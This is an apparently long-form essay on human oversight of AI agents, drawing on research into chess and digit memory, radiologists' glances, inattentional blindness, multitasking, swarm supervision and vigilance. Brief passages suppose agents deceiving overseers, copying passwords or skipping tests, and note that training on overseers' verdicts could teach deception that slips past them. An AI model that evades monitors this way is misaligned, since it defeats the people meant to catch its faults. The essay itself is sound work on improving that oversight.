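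An overseer who had watched hundreds of database changes might form a template too. Its core would be the usual order of steps (back up, copy, check, switch over), and its slots would hold the names and sizes. If an agent skipped the backup, the overseer would notice the missing step without reasoning about it.

But a person who knows what usually happens may also remember things that did not happen. De Groot pointed out that a player could get more than 44 per cent of a chess position right just by setting up the average position from master games. Chase and Simon noticed that after their master had placed the pieces he remembered well, he often seemed to work out where the rest ought to be. An overseer who is used to seeing a backup could similarly remember one that was never made.

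The master's advantage was also much smaller when he did not have to remember anything. In a second task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and they could look back at it as often as they liked. The master picked up no more pieces per look than the beginner, about two, and was only a fifth quicker (2.8 seconds between pieces when he looked back, against 3.5 for the beginner). Copying requires no judgement, so this result is weak evidence of how well a master would spot a mistake. But it suggests that a display should keep its evidence on the screen, so that overseers depend less on a trained memory.

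### From seven digits to eighty

Chess masters are already skilled when researchers test them, so nobody can tell how much of their skill comes from talent. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon avoided this problem by following one student, Faloon himself, from his first day of practice. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that he went from remembering 7 digits to 79 after a little over 230 hours of practice. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes how he did it.

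An experimenter read random digits aloud, one per second, and Faloon repeated them in order. If he got them right, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his span jumped. Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear groups of digits as running times. The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that could not be times, so 896 became a very old man, aged 89.6 years.

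Chase and Ericsson tested whether his memory span depended on the running times. When they gave him lists that he couldn't turn into times, he fell almost to his starting level on one of their two measures. A few days later they gave him lists made up entirely of possible times, and his span rose by 27 per cent.

The running times alone would not have taken him to 79 digits, because he could keep only three or four groups in order. So before each list he decided how to divide it, for instance into several groups of four followed by several groups of three, and he arranged those groups into larger ones so that each running time had a known place. Another volunteer invented codes that were just as good, based on dates and times of day (9365342 was 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m.), but she never developed such a structure. She got stuck at about 18 digits and eventually gave up.

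A random digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so we can work out what practice changed:

| | First day | After 250 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Digits remembered | 7 | 80 |
| Information remembered | 23 bits | 266 bits |
| Size of one unit | 1 digit (3.3 bits) | 3 or 4 digits (about 12 bits) |
| Number of units | 7 | 22 |
| Time to hear the list | 7 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Information heard per second | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |

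Faloon's units became nearly four times as large, and his filing system let him keep three times as many of them, which together account for the elevenfold growth in his digit span. The digits still arrived at one per second. When the experimenters read three digits per second (10 bits per second), he could not turn them into running times, and his span dropped to 8 or 9 digits, where it stayed for more than a year and a half of practice. He eventually managed about 11 digits at five per second.

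Practice did make him faster when he set the pace himself. In one test, he pressed a button to call up each digit. He spent 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on each digit in a group, then paused to code the group. Over two years, those pauses shrank to less than a second, so a group of four digits took him about two seconds. Four digits carry 13.3 bits, which makes his rate roughly 7 bits per second. Although his memory for digits was eleven times the normal size, this rate is in the same range as those of the typists and champions in Zheng and Meister's survey.

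He was also still coding each group of digits while the next one arrived, about 4 to 7 seconds behind, much as the telegraphers wrote several words behind the signal. After the last digit, he usually waited between 30 seconds and two minutes before he began to recall. Such delays do no harm in a memory test, but a person overseeing an AI agent may have to stop it sooner.

Other people can be taught Faloon's method in less time than he took to develop it. Chase and Ericsson taught it to a second runner, who after about 75 hours was slightly ahead of where Faloon had been at that stage. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports that two young adults with average memories learned to reproduce 80 to 90 digits after instruction based on the same theory. A company that found a good way to group an agent's actions could likewise teach it to new overseers instead of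 waiting for each to discover it.

The skill stayed with digits. After three months of practice, Chase and Ericsson tested Faloon on consonants, and he could repeat about six.

### Half a second with an X-ray

A radiologist's task is closer to an overseer's, because both have to decide whether something is wrong. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed chest X-rays to experienced radiologists for a fifth of a second, too short for the eyes to move to a second spot. *The first moments of medical image perception* (Wolfe, Evans and Drew, 2018) reports that the radiologists correctly classified 70 per cent of the images as normal or abnormal, and almost all of them when they had unlimited time.

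Karla Evans and colleagues ran a larger test in 2013. They showed 55 radiologists 100 pairs of mammograms (breast X-rays), each pair for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Half the pairs contained a subtle sign of cancer. After each pair, the radiologists marked where they thought the abnormality was and then rated how abnormal the case looked. They could tell abnormal cases from normal ones better than chance, and about equally well at every duration, but they could not locate the abnormality.

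Researchers describe such performance with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, the false alarm rate is the share of normal images they call abnormal, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second reach a d′ of about 1. At that level, someone who makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate catches 69 per cent of the abnormal cases and raises a false alarm on 31 per cent of the normal ones. If half the images are abnormal, each of these judgements provides about 0.11 bits of information.

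Untrained people perform at chance when judging mammograms, and *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that unlimited time does not help them. Chest X-rays are a little easier for them. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, 26 radiologists and 26 untrained people looked for small lumps called nodules in chest X-rays shown for a fifth of a second. The radiologists caught 64 per cent of the nodules and the untrained people caught 49 per cent. If half the images contained a nodule, the overall scores imply false alarm rates of about 38 and 41 per cent, so most of the radiologists' advantage came from catching more nodules.

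What the radiologists pick up seems to be spread across the whole image. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed radiologists only the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other one. The radiologists could still tell these images from those of healthy women, with a d′ of 0.59. They even did slightly better than chance with small patches that contained no tumour, each about an eighth of a breast, where their d′ was 0.33 to 0.40. Independent pieces of evidence add up by the square root of their number, so eight such patches would give a d′ of

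√8 × 0.33 ≈ 0.9 to √8 × 0.40 ≈ 1.1,

which is about what radiologists achieve with a whole image. They appear to pool a weak signal from everywhere at once. This is the best example so far of a person resting one quick judgement on a lot of evidence, which is what the advocates of visual displays want for overseers.

A glance can also catch something that careful reading missed. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) briefly showed 23 radiologists mammograms that earlier readers had reported as normal, from women who were found to have cancer at a later screening. The radiologists could detect something abnormal even in images without visible signs of cancer.

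But a first impression is a poor basis for a final decision. About 3 in 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. With a d′ of 1, a radiologist who glanced at 1,000 mammograms would catch two of the three cancers and raise about 310 false alarms. Normal reading in North America recalls about 100 women in 1,000 and misses 20 to 30 per cent of cancers, so it finds about as many cancers with a third as many false alarms. An overseer with the same skill could glance at all 949 sessions of the enzyme search in eight minutes, but would then have to open about 300 of them and would still miss three in ten faults.

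First impressions are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, only 13 radiologists had 0.6 or better agreement between their own two sets of ratings, and agreement between radiologists was 0.31. A company that wanted to use overseers' hunches might benefit from averaging several people's, which would cancel out some of the noise.

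In ordinary work, the first impression mainly guides where radiologists look next. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites a finding that radiologists look directly at two thirds of breast cancers within the first second. They also look at less of the image than trainees do, because they have learned which places they can skip.

### The gorilla in the lung

Experts who filter out what seems irrelevant can miss something unexpected. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

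People without medical training also missed the gorilla and found far fewer nodules, so expertise did not cause the blindness, though it gave little protection against it. The experiment is also somewhat unfair, since a gorilla has no medical significance. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, lists other studies in which the unexpected object mattered. In one, by Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021), the scans showed a large breast tumour, and two thirds of the radiologists who were looking for lung nodules failed to report it. Of the other radiologists, who were asked to report any abnormality, only 3 per cent missed it.

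The instruction made more difference here than any training could have. If a company tells its overseers to watch for agents that delete files, they may not notice an agent copying passwords, even when they look straight at it. A broader instruction is easy to try, but it may slow people down, and someone told to look for everything may search less well for each thing.

Radiologists more often miss an abnormality when they have already found another in the same case. *Satisfaction of search* tested this with a simulated medical image reading task and found that people who missed a second target tended to have stopped searching early. An overseer who has caught an agent in one error should probably check the rest of the session as carefully as if they had found nothing.

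### When experience can be trusted

Some people with decades of experience judge no better than beginners, though they feel as sure as the chess master. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of fire commanders, set out two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns from which the expert can judge what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through many cases with prompt and clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often meet these conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein warn that the confidence of such forecasters and share pickers does not show whether their judgements are sound.

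Chess and repeating digits meet all the conditions, but radiology only partly meets them. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested had practised for 15 to 20 years on average and read more than 7,000 cases a year, so the typical participant had seen well over 100,000. But Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that radiologists learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses, while anaesthetists see the effects of their actions almost at once. This may partly explain why radiologists' first impressions are real but weak.

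Feedback can also be prompt and clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

Overseers face a milder version of this. When they stop an agent, they never find out whether it would have done harm, so every stop can feel justified. Letting it continue also feels like a success if nothing seems to go wrong, even if a fault comes to light a year later. One remedy would be to let a sample of the stopped sessions continue in a sealed copy of the system, where they can do no damage, and tell the overseers what happened.

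### How much practice explains, and how far it carries

After his work on digit span, Ericsson argued that experts owe their performance mainly to deliberate practice, his term for effortful training on specific weaknesses, with immediate feedback and usually a teacher. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald (2014) tested this by combining 88 studies that had measured both practice and performance. Differences in practice accounted for 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions.

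Ericsson replied that many of these studies had counted hours that were not deliberate practice, such as time spent in classes or playing with friends. In a reanalysis with Kyle Harwell (2019), he kept only studies that came closer to his definition. The share explained by practice rose to 29 per cent, or 61 per cent after a correction for how imprecisely people report their past practice. That correction is large, so confidence in the higher figure depends on how inaccurate one thinks those reports are. Both figures leave a good deal that hours of practice do not explain.

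The percentages measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much anyone improves. If every overseer in a company trained for 200 hours and doubled their detection rate, practice would explain none of the differences between them. Macnamara's comparison of predictable and unpredictable activities matters more for overseers. Practice explained 24 per cent of the differences in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4 per cent in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. This agrees with Kahneman and Klein. Overseeing open-ended work by AI agents seems closer to the unpredictable activities.

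*Transfer*, the use of a trained skill on untrained material or tasks, is usually narrow. Faloon's consonants and the random chessboards are both examples. Masters even remember a real position less well if the experimenter mirrors the board, which suggests that their chunks include where the pieces stand. Giovanni Sala and Gobet (2017) examined whether chess lessons, music lessons or memory training improve general abilities, and found that the apparent benefits shrink towards zero in better-designed studies. A course in "noticing things" would therefore be a poor use of overseers' time.

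### Learning a model before it is replaced

Overseers of AI agents need to see ordinary work to learn what normal looks like. They have plenty of it, since the agents produce more in a day than anyone could study in a month.

An overseer of AI systems may see far fewer serious faults than a radiologist sees cancers. At 3 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 7,650 screening cases a year sees about 23 cancers a year, or more than 400 in a 19-year career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer reviews 50 sessions a day, that one session in 1,000 contains a serious fault, and that the developer replaces the model after six months. The overseer will have seen about 6,000 sessions and six serious faults, and will have learned from only two of those faults if just a third are confirmed.

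Planted faults can provide enough examples for practice, with immediate and correct feedback. Short drills of this kind have helped pilots read instruments and ordinary people spot AI-generated faces. An overseer who reviewed 60 recorded sessions a day, ten of them with a fault, would encounter 200 faults in a month of 20 working days. Whether the skill carries over to real faults depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them. Researchers can only plant faults they have thought of, and trainees may miss other kinds, as people missed the gorilla. The final test should therefore include some kinds of fault that the training left out.

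Whether the patterns are regular is the hardest condition to judge. Many of an agent's mistakes come from the nature of the work. A database change without a backup is dangerous whichever model makes it, so templates based on the work should still apply when the model changes. But the spectrogram readers' trouble with a new speaker suggests that knowledge of one model's tendencies, such as how it phrases uncertain answers, may be useless after the next release.

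The signs of deception may change even within one model's lifetime, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance because radiologists have learned to recognise it. If a developer trains a model on its overseers' verdicts, the training rewards whatever gets past them, so the signs they have learned to look for may disappear while the deception continues. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the verdicts of some overseers out of the training.

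## Can practice let one person follow many streams at once?

An overseer who has learned to judge one agent's work at a glance may still have to watch several agents at once. The chess players, memory experts and radiologists each attended to one thing at a time. When two tasks arrive together, people usually handle the second one late, even if both are very simple.

### Why the second task waits

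Suppose someone has to press a key when a light comes on and say a word when a tone sounds. They respond to both at their normal speed if the tone comes a second or more after the light, but they respond late to the tone if it comes within a fraction of a second. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*. It lasts several hundred milliseconds according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*, and half a second or more according to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*. A half-second delay adds about seven metres to the braking distance of a car at 30 miles an hour.

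The standard explanation is that people have a single channel for choosing responses. In the account that Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024) review in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, a person perceives a signal, chooses a response and then makes the movement. Perceiving and moving can overlap with another task, but people can choose only one response at a time. If P₁ and P₂ are the times needed to perceive the two signals, C₁ the time needed to choose the first response and t the gap between the signals, the second task waits for

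P₁ + C₁ − t − P₂

whenever that is more than zero. Say it takes 100 milliseconds to perceive either signal and 250 to choose the first response. A tone that comes 50 milliseconds after the light then waits for 200 milliseconds, and one that comes 250 milliseconds after it does not wait at all. In a rival account, which *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes, both choices go on at once but share a limited capacity, so each takes longer.

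A half-second delay rarely matters to someone overseeing an agent, but a queue of judgements would matter more. If it takes ten seconds to decide whether an action is safe, and people can make only one such decision at a time, then when ten agents need a decision at once, the last one waits a minute and a half before the person gets to it.

### Practising two tasks together

Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser (1976) had two students read short stories while writing down words that an experimenter dictated. The students practised for about five hours a week over four months. At first they read much more slowly than usual. After about six weeks, they read as fast and understood as much as they did without dictation. Later they could write down each word's category instead of the word itself and still read at normal speed.

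The experiment is famous because both tasks involve language and meaning, as an overseer's tasks do. But a reader can pause for a fraction of a second without anyone noticing, so average reading speed can't show whether the students did two things at once or switched quickly between them. Partway through the training, the students could also recall only 35 of the thousands of words they had written from dictation. An overseer who handled a second stream this way might respond to it correctly but be unable to say afterwards what was in it.

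In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues timed two simpler tasks to the millisecond. Eight students saw a circle in one of three positions and pressed the matching key. They also heard a low, medium or high tone and said "one", "two" or "three". They earned money for being fast at both and could answer in either order. By the end of five sessions, they had done each task about 2,000 times. Another experiment, with eleven new students and six sessions, used four positions and scrambled the keys, so the leftmost circle no longer went with the leftmost finger.

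The table shows how much slower people were with both tasks together than with one task alone.

| Task | Extra time in the first session with both tasks | Extra time in the last session |
|---|---|---|
| Matching keys | 46 ms | 4 ms |
| Tones, alongside matching keys | 121 ms | 11 ms |
| Scrambled keys | 292 ms | 56 ms |
| Tones, alongside scrambled keys | 522 ms | 96 ms |

With matching keys, the slowdown from doing both tasks at once had almost disappeared, although people still misnamed the tone on 5.4 per cent of these trials, compared with 3.1 per cent when they did only the tone task. With scrambled keys, some people did both tasks with almost no slowdown, while others still slowed down considerably.

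This skill would not have taken anyone past the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister found in many activities. Each answer picks one of three possibilities, which carries 1.6 bits. Two answers in 456 milliseconds make about 7 bits per second, even ignoring errors. Doing the same two tasks one after the other would give 4.4 bits per second.

### Did the channel widen, or did the tasks get shorter?

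Schumacher and colleagues concluded that practised people can choose two responses at the same time, and that any remaining delay comes from caution. As evidence, they brought the same students back and told them always to answer the tone aloud before pressing a key. The delay returned, and key-press errors rose from 2.6 to 12 per cent as the gap between the signals shrank. But the new rule would have caused some delay by itself, because the students normally pressed the key about 170 milliseconds before they spoke and now had to hold back a key press that was ready.

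Defenders of the single channel can also point to that head start. If people chose the key before they were ready to choose the word, the two choices never competed. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) reports two experiments that reduced such confounding effects and found that the tasks still interfered with each other. *Learning to achieve perfect timesharing* describes a computer model of the mind that can make only one choice at a time. With practice, the model made each choice in 50 milliseconds or less, and the expected delay from doing two tasks together was often under 10 milliseconds. A remaining delay of 4 or 11 milliseconds therefore can't settle whether people are limited to one choice at a time.

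Brain scans have not settled the question either. In 2009 Paul Dux and colleagues trained seven people daily for two weeks to respond to pictures with a finger and to sounds with a syllable, and scanned their brains three times during the training. After training, the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in decisions, still seemed to handle the tasks one by one, but Scientific American reports that it did so about ten times faster. Dux said, "It's not like you become able to multitask", and explained that people only become very quick at each task.

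A 2026 study reached the opposite conclusion with more practice and a different task. *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (Georgetown University, 2026) describes how Maximilian Riesenhuber and Patrick Cox trained people to sort blended pictures of cars into two categories. The participants did more than 30,000 trials over five to ten weeks, mostly as a game on a phone or laptop. Lehigh University reports that the first 6,000 trials took four hours, so the whole training probably took about 20 hours. Early on, sorting the cars activated the prefrontal cortex. By the end, an area of the temporal cortex that recognises objects did the sorting and passed the result directly to the areas that produce a response. The more completely the sorting had shifted to the temporal cortex, the better people could watch coloured discs at the edge of the screen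 while sorting. ScienceAlert cautions that the study was small.

Torsten Schubert's group at the University of Halle disagrees. Carrier Management (2026) reports that its participants practised for up to 12 days, doing one task with a hand while saying whether a tone was high, medium or low. They became fast and accurate at both tasks, but according to the German science news service idw, even the smallest changes to the tasks made them slower and less accurate again. Schubert concludes that the brain had learned to arrange the steps of the two tasks so that they no longer interfered with each other, but still did not run them fully in parallel.

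Both sides may be right about the tasks they trained people to do. The Georgetown participants learned to recognise a category, which the visual system may be able to do without the prefrontal cortex, while Dux and Schubert trained people to link arbitrary signals with arbitrary responses. If this difference explains the conflicting results, an overseer could learn to recognise a familiar kind of fault in one stream while thinking about another. The overseer would still have to deal with two agents one at a time if each needed careful thought, because practice cannot reduce the time it takes to read an unfamiliar plan to 50 milliseconds.

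Practice may also make it easier to update two things held in memory. In *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice*, six students held a number and a position in mind and changed each according to a series of instructions. After 24 sessions, making both changes together took no longer than making the slower one alone. An overseer tracking the states of two agents does something similar, though those states are much more complex.

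Gains were much smaller in a task more like monitoring. In *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer*, people identified shapes while tracking a moving object. Doing both at once lowered their accuracy by 15.6 points before training and 12.8 points afterwards, averaged over two groups that trained differently. The improvement did not carry over to other tasks.

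People learn more when they practise tasks at the same time than when they practise them separately. Schubert and colleagues review several studies that found this advantage, sometimes even with new pictures and sounds, but it disappeared when the tasks were difficult. Overseers should therefore probably train with several streams running, though the benefit is least certain for hard judgements, where they most need help.

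Most of these experiments also gave each task its own sense and its own response. But an overseer's agents usually all produce text on a screen, and nobody can read two passages at once. Cox similarly says that texting while driving will never be safe, because the driver's eyes leave the road. Practice can help with the choosing, but someone still has to arrange the signals so that the eyes can take them in together.

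### Signals that always mean the same thing

The best evidence that people can learn to watch many items at once comes from Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin (1977). Their participants memorised up to four characters and then watched a rapid series of 20 pictures, each containing up to four characters. They had to say whether any of the memorised characters had appeared.

In one condition, which Schneider and Shiffrin called *consistent mapping*, participants always looked for digits among letters, so a digit always called for the same response. In the other, called *varied mapping*, they looked for letters among letters, and a letter they had to find on one trial could be one to ignore on the next.

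With consistent mapping, people performed well when each picture stayed up for 80 milliseconds, and the number of characters they were looking for or looking at made little difference. With varied mapping, they needed about 400 milliseconds per picture, and every added character made the search harder. At 80 milliseconds per picture, participants saw up to 50 characters each second and gave a single yes-or-no answer based on all of them.

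Psychologists call this kind of performance *automatic*, meaning that a practised task needs little attention and suffers little when done alongside a second task. Automaticity seems to depend on a constant link between signal and response. In *Practice Induces Function-Specific Changes in Brain Activity* (2008), van Raalten, Ramsey and colleagues likewise say that tasks people can automate typically pair repeated information with a constant response.

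People had a lifetime of experience with digits, so Shiffrin and Schneider also trained a new distinction. Participants looked for consonants from the first part of the alphabet among consonants from the last part. They improved greatly over 2,100 trials, and then the experimenters swapped the two sets. Participants did worse after the swap than they had at the very start, and they took nearly 1,000 trials to get back to that starting level. The old targets also kept attracting attention when people tried to ignore them.

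Someone who watches an agent's raw actions is mostly in the varied condition. Deleting a file is normal in a temporary folder and a disaster in a customer database, so the overseer has to think about each deletion. An encoder can check the context first and produce a consistent signal. If a square turns red only when an agent touches something outside its task, red always means the overseer should look, and practice could make that response automatic.

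A new model can cause the harmful reversal. Suppose one model tends to write long explanations when it has skipped a test, and its overseers learn to react to them. If the next model writes long explanations when it has been especially careful, experienced overseers may do worse than newcomers for a while. *Anodal tDCS applied during multitasking training leads to transferable performance gains* cites a finding that practice at choosing responses does not carry over even to the same task when the signals are paired with different responses. A company that replaces its models every few months would do well to keep the meaning of every colour and sound on the display the same and have engineers adjust the encoder to each new model.

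### How many machines can one person run?

Researchers who study teams of people and robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, estimate how many machines a person can run from two times. The neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. The interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it going again. The number of machines, called the fan-out, is

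fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If an agent works for ten minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of someone's time, the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The person spends ten minutes on the other five agents and returns just as the first one needs help. If practice cuts the two minutes to one, the fan-out rises to 11. If the person instead needs an extra 30 seconds to remember what each agent was doing, it falls to 5.

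These figures assume that no two agents need help at the same time. If the times vary at random around the same averages, six agents sometimes need help together, and a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly three minutes each. An agent that has stopped to ask a question can usually wait. The formula is less reassuring for an agent that is doing something wrong, because that agent does not stop and call for help. An overseer who visits six agents in turn leaves each one unobserved for ten minutes at a time.

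The formula also shows that one person can run a very large number of agents only if the agents can work alone for long periods. With two-minute interactions, running 949 agents at once would require each agent to work unattended for over 31 hours. Even if practice cut each interaction to ten seconds, each agent would have to run safely on its own for more than two and a half hours.

### A hundred robots and one commander

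DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such numbers outdoors. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer "Yes!". In November 2021, their team sent small flying and ground robots into a mock town on a US Army base to search buildings, find targets and disable simulated threats. A commander in a virtual-reality headset saw the town as a model on a table and gave orders with two hand controllers.

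Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped develop the system. They had worked on the project for four years and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. The exercise included no comparison with beginners, so it shows what two experts could do but not how much of their performance came from practice.

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech during twelve shifts. Every five seconds, a program combined these into an estimate of workload from 0 to 100, with 60 or above counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were at overload level, and these occurred in eight of the twelve shifts. The worst period was the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for distinguished visitors, when the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible and 16 per cent of the estimates were at overload level.

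The number of robots explains little of this. The highest average workload came in an indoor rehearsal with only 26 simulated robots, although the microphone data were missing that day and the program used a model's estimates instead. The longest stretch of overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came while the team was dealing with a failing radio network.

The robots needed little attention because they did most things themselves. They planned their routes, avoided obstacles and tried to get around one another when their paths were blocked. Flying robots returned to base when their batteries ran low. The team had prepared mission plans in advance, so a commander could launch dozens of robots with one signal. For later orders, a program could pick suitable robots nearby. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety and passed on messages.

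The commanders struggled when this automation failed. In some shifts they had to pick robots one at a time, because the program might have launched a real robot near the safety crew instead of a simulated one. One commander felt "red lined" by this work and said it left no attention for anything else. The same commander said they were "flying blind" at another point, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

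The workload figures are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Even a comfortable workload would not prove good oversight, because a person who misses most robot errors may feel relaxed. The study did not measure how many errors the commanders noticed.

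### Three coding agents

People who run AI coding agents report much smaller numbers. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers for *ParallelPilot*. Most worked with two to four agents at once, and three was the most common number. The most each developer had ever run at once was usually between three and eight. One developer handed small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

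The fan-out formula implies that three agents would keep a person fully busy if each ran unattended for only twice as long as an interaction took. This seems plausible when the agents produce so much to read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens per second, six to nine times faster than the average adult's reading speed of about five.

The software engineer Addy Osmani also thinks that most people can properly review only a low single-digit number of agents. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), he compares the developer to the one part of a computer program that cannot run in parallel. A rule called Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a share s of the work has to go through one person and N agents divide up the rest, the work gets done faster by a factor of

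1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

If a fifth of the work needs the person's judgement, three agents make it 2.1 times as fast, eight make it 3.3 times as fast and 20 make it 4.2 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than five times as fast. Osmani writes that running 20 agents nonetheless feels very productive. He also writes that people who try to keep up by effort alone start accepting code without forming an opinion of it.

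Long and colleagues then tested whether better tools could raise the number. They built a planner and a dashboard that shows at a glance which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers worked on two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the new tools and one without, for up to 20 minutes each. With the tools, they ran a peak of 3.3 agents at once on average, up from 2.3, and completed 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2. Afterwards they thought they could comfortably supervise four agents with the tools, and two or three without. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

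Nobody in the trial had to review the code, so even 3.3 agents is a generous estimate of how many one person could oversee. If each task had needed three minutes of review, 5.7 tasks would have taken 17 of the 20 minutes. The trial also contained no planted faults, so it measured how many agents people could keep working but not how many they could have supervised safely.

For now, developers who want to run more agents mostly have other agents do some of the monitoring. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a developer who built a relay to pass messages between two coding agents. The relay freezes and alerts the developer "if anything weird happens". This lengthens the neglect time, because the developer can ignore both agents while all seems well. But the developer will then see only what the relay flags as weird.

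## What does sustained watching cost, and does training reduce it?

A developer whose relay flags anything weird between two agents spends most of the time waiting for a flag. People find it tiring to wait for something rare, and they tend to miss more as time goes on.

### How researchers measure effort

The best-known measure of *mental workload*, the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up, is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. They then go through all 15 pairs of these items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If rᵢ is the rating of an item and wᵢ is the number of times the person chose it, the score is

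workload = (1/15) Σ wᵢ rᵢ.

The questionnaire is cheap and easy to use. But people fill it in from memory, so an hour with four very hard minutes may get the same score as an hour of moderate effort. Someone who stopped paying attention halfway through may honestly report that the work was easy.

Researchers can measure effort without relying on opinion by adding a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light flashes. The slower people respond, the less attention the main task has left them. However, the extra task changes the situation and may even make a bored overseer more alert. It can also miss effort that doesn't compete with it.

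Pupil size, heart rate and brain waves let researchers track workload from moment to moment without interrupting anyone. But pupils also respond to screen brightness, and coffee or fear can raise heart rate. Even the program that tracked the swarm commanders' workload had to use a model to estimate the visual part.

A secondary task could also show whether the vests, belts and camera sounds described earlier still take up attention once people know them well. One wearer of the wristband said he no longer had to interpret its buzzes. If using it had become automatic for him, he should respond to the light almost as fast while using it as without it. The studies of the dental chair, the vOICe and the wristband measured accuracy and sometimes speed, which can improve while the effort stays high. Schneider and Shiffrin's results suggest that the effort should fall most for a signal that always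 means the same thing, such as north on a belt. It would probably fall much less for a street scene turned into sound, where the user has to work out something new each time.

### Two hours with Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth noticed that radar operators detected less the longer they watched. He reproduced this decline in the laboratory with a pointer that jumped round a blank dial once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and the watcher had to press a key. In his results, published in 1948, watchers caught about 84 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 per cent in the second, 73 per cent in the third and 72 per cent in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*.

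Later studies found a similar pattern. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a 15 per cent fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

Shorter shifts would therefore help overseers less than one might expect. Mackworth's watchers caught 76 per cent of the double jumps over the full two hours. Four people taking half an hour each would have caught 84 per cent, still missing about one in six. To avoid most of the decline, a company would have to change its overseers every few minutes, and each new one would need time to learn what the agents were doing.

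With a harder task, the decline can appear within nine minutes. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, flashed a grey character on a patterned background for a twenty-fifth of a second, about once a second. Students had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. Among students who got no feedback, the share of zeros caught fell by about 13 percentage points from the first of five blocks to the last, according to the fitted trend.

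### Worn out or bored?

According to overload theories, watching uses up a limited supply of attention that only rest can restore, whereas in underload theories watching is so dull that people's minds wander. A worn-out overseer needs a break, but a bored one might do better with more to do.

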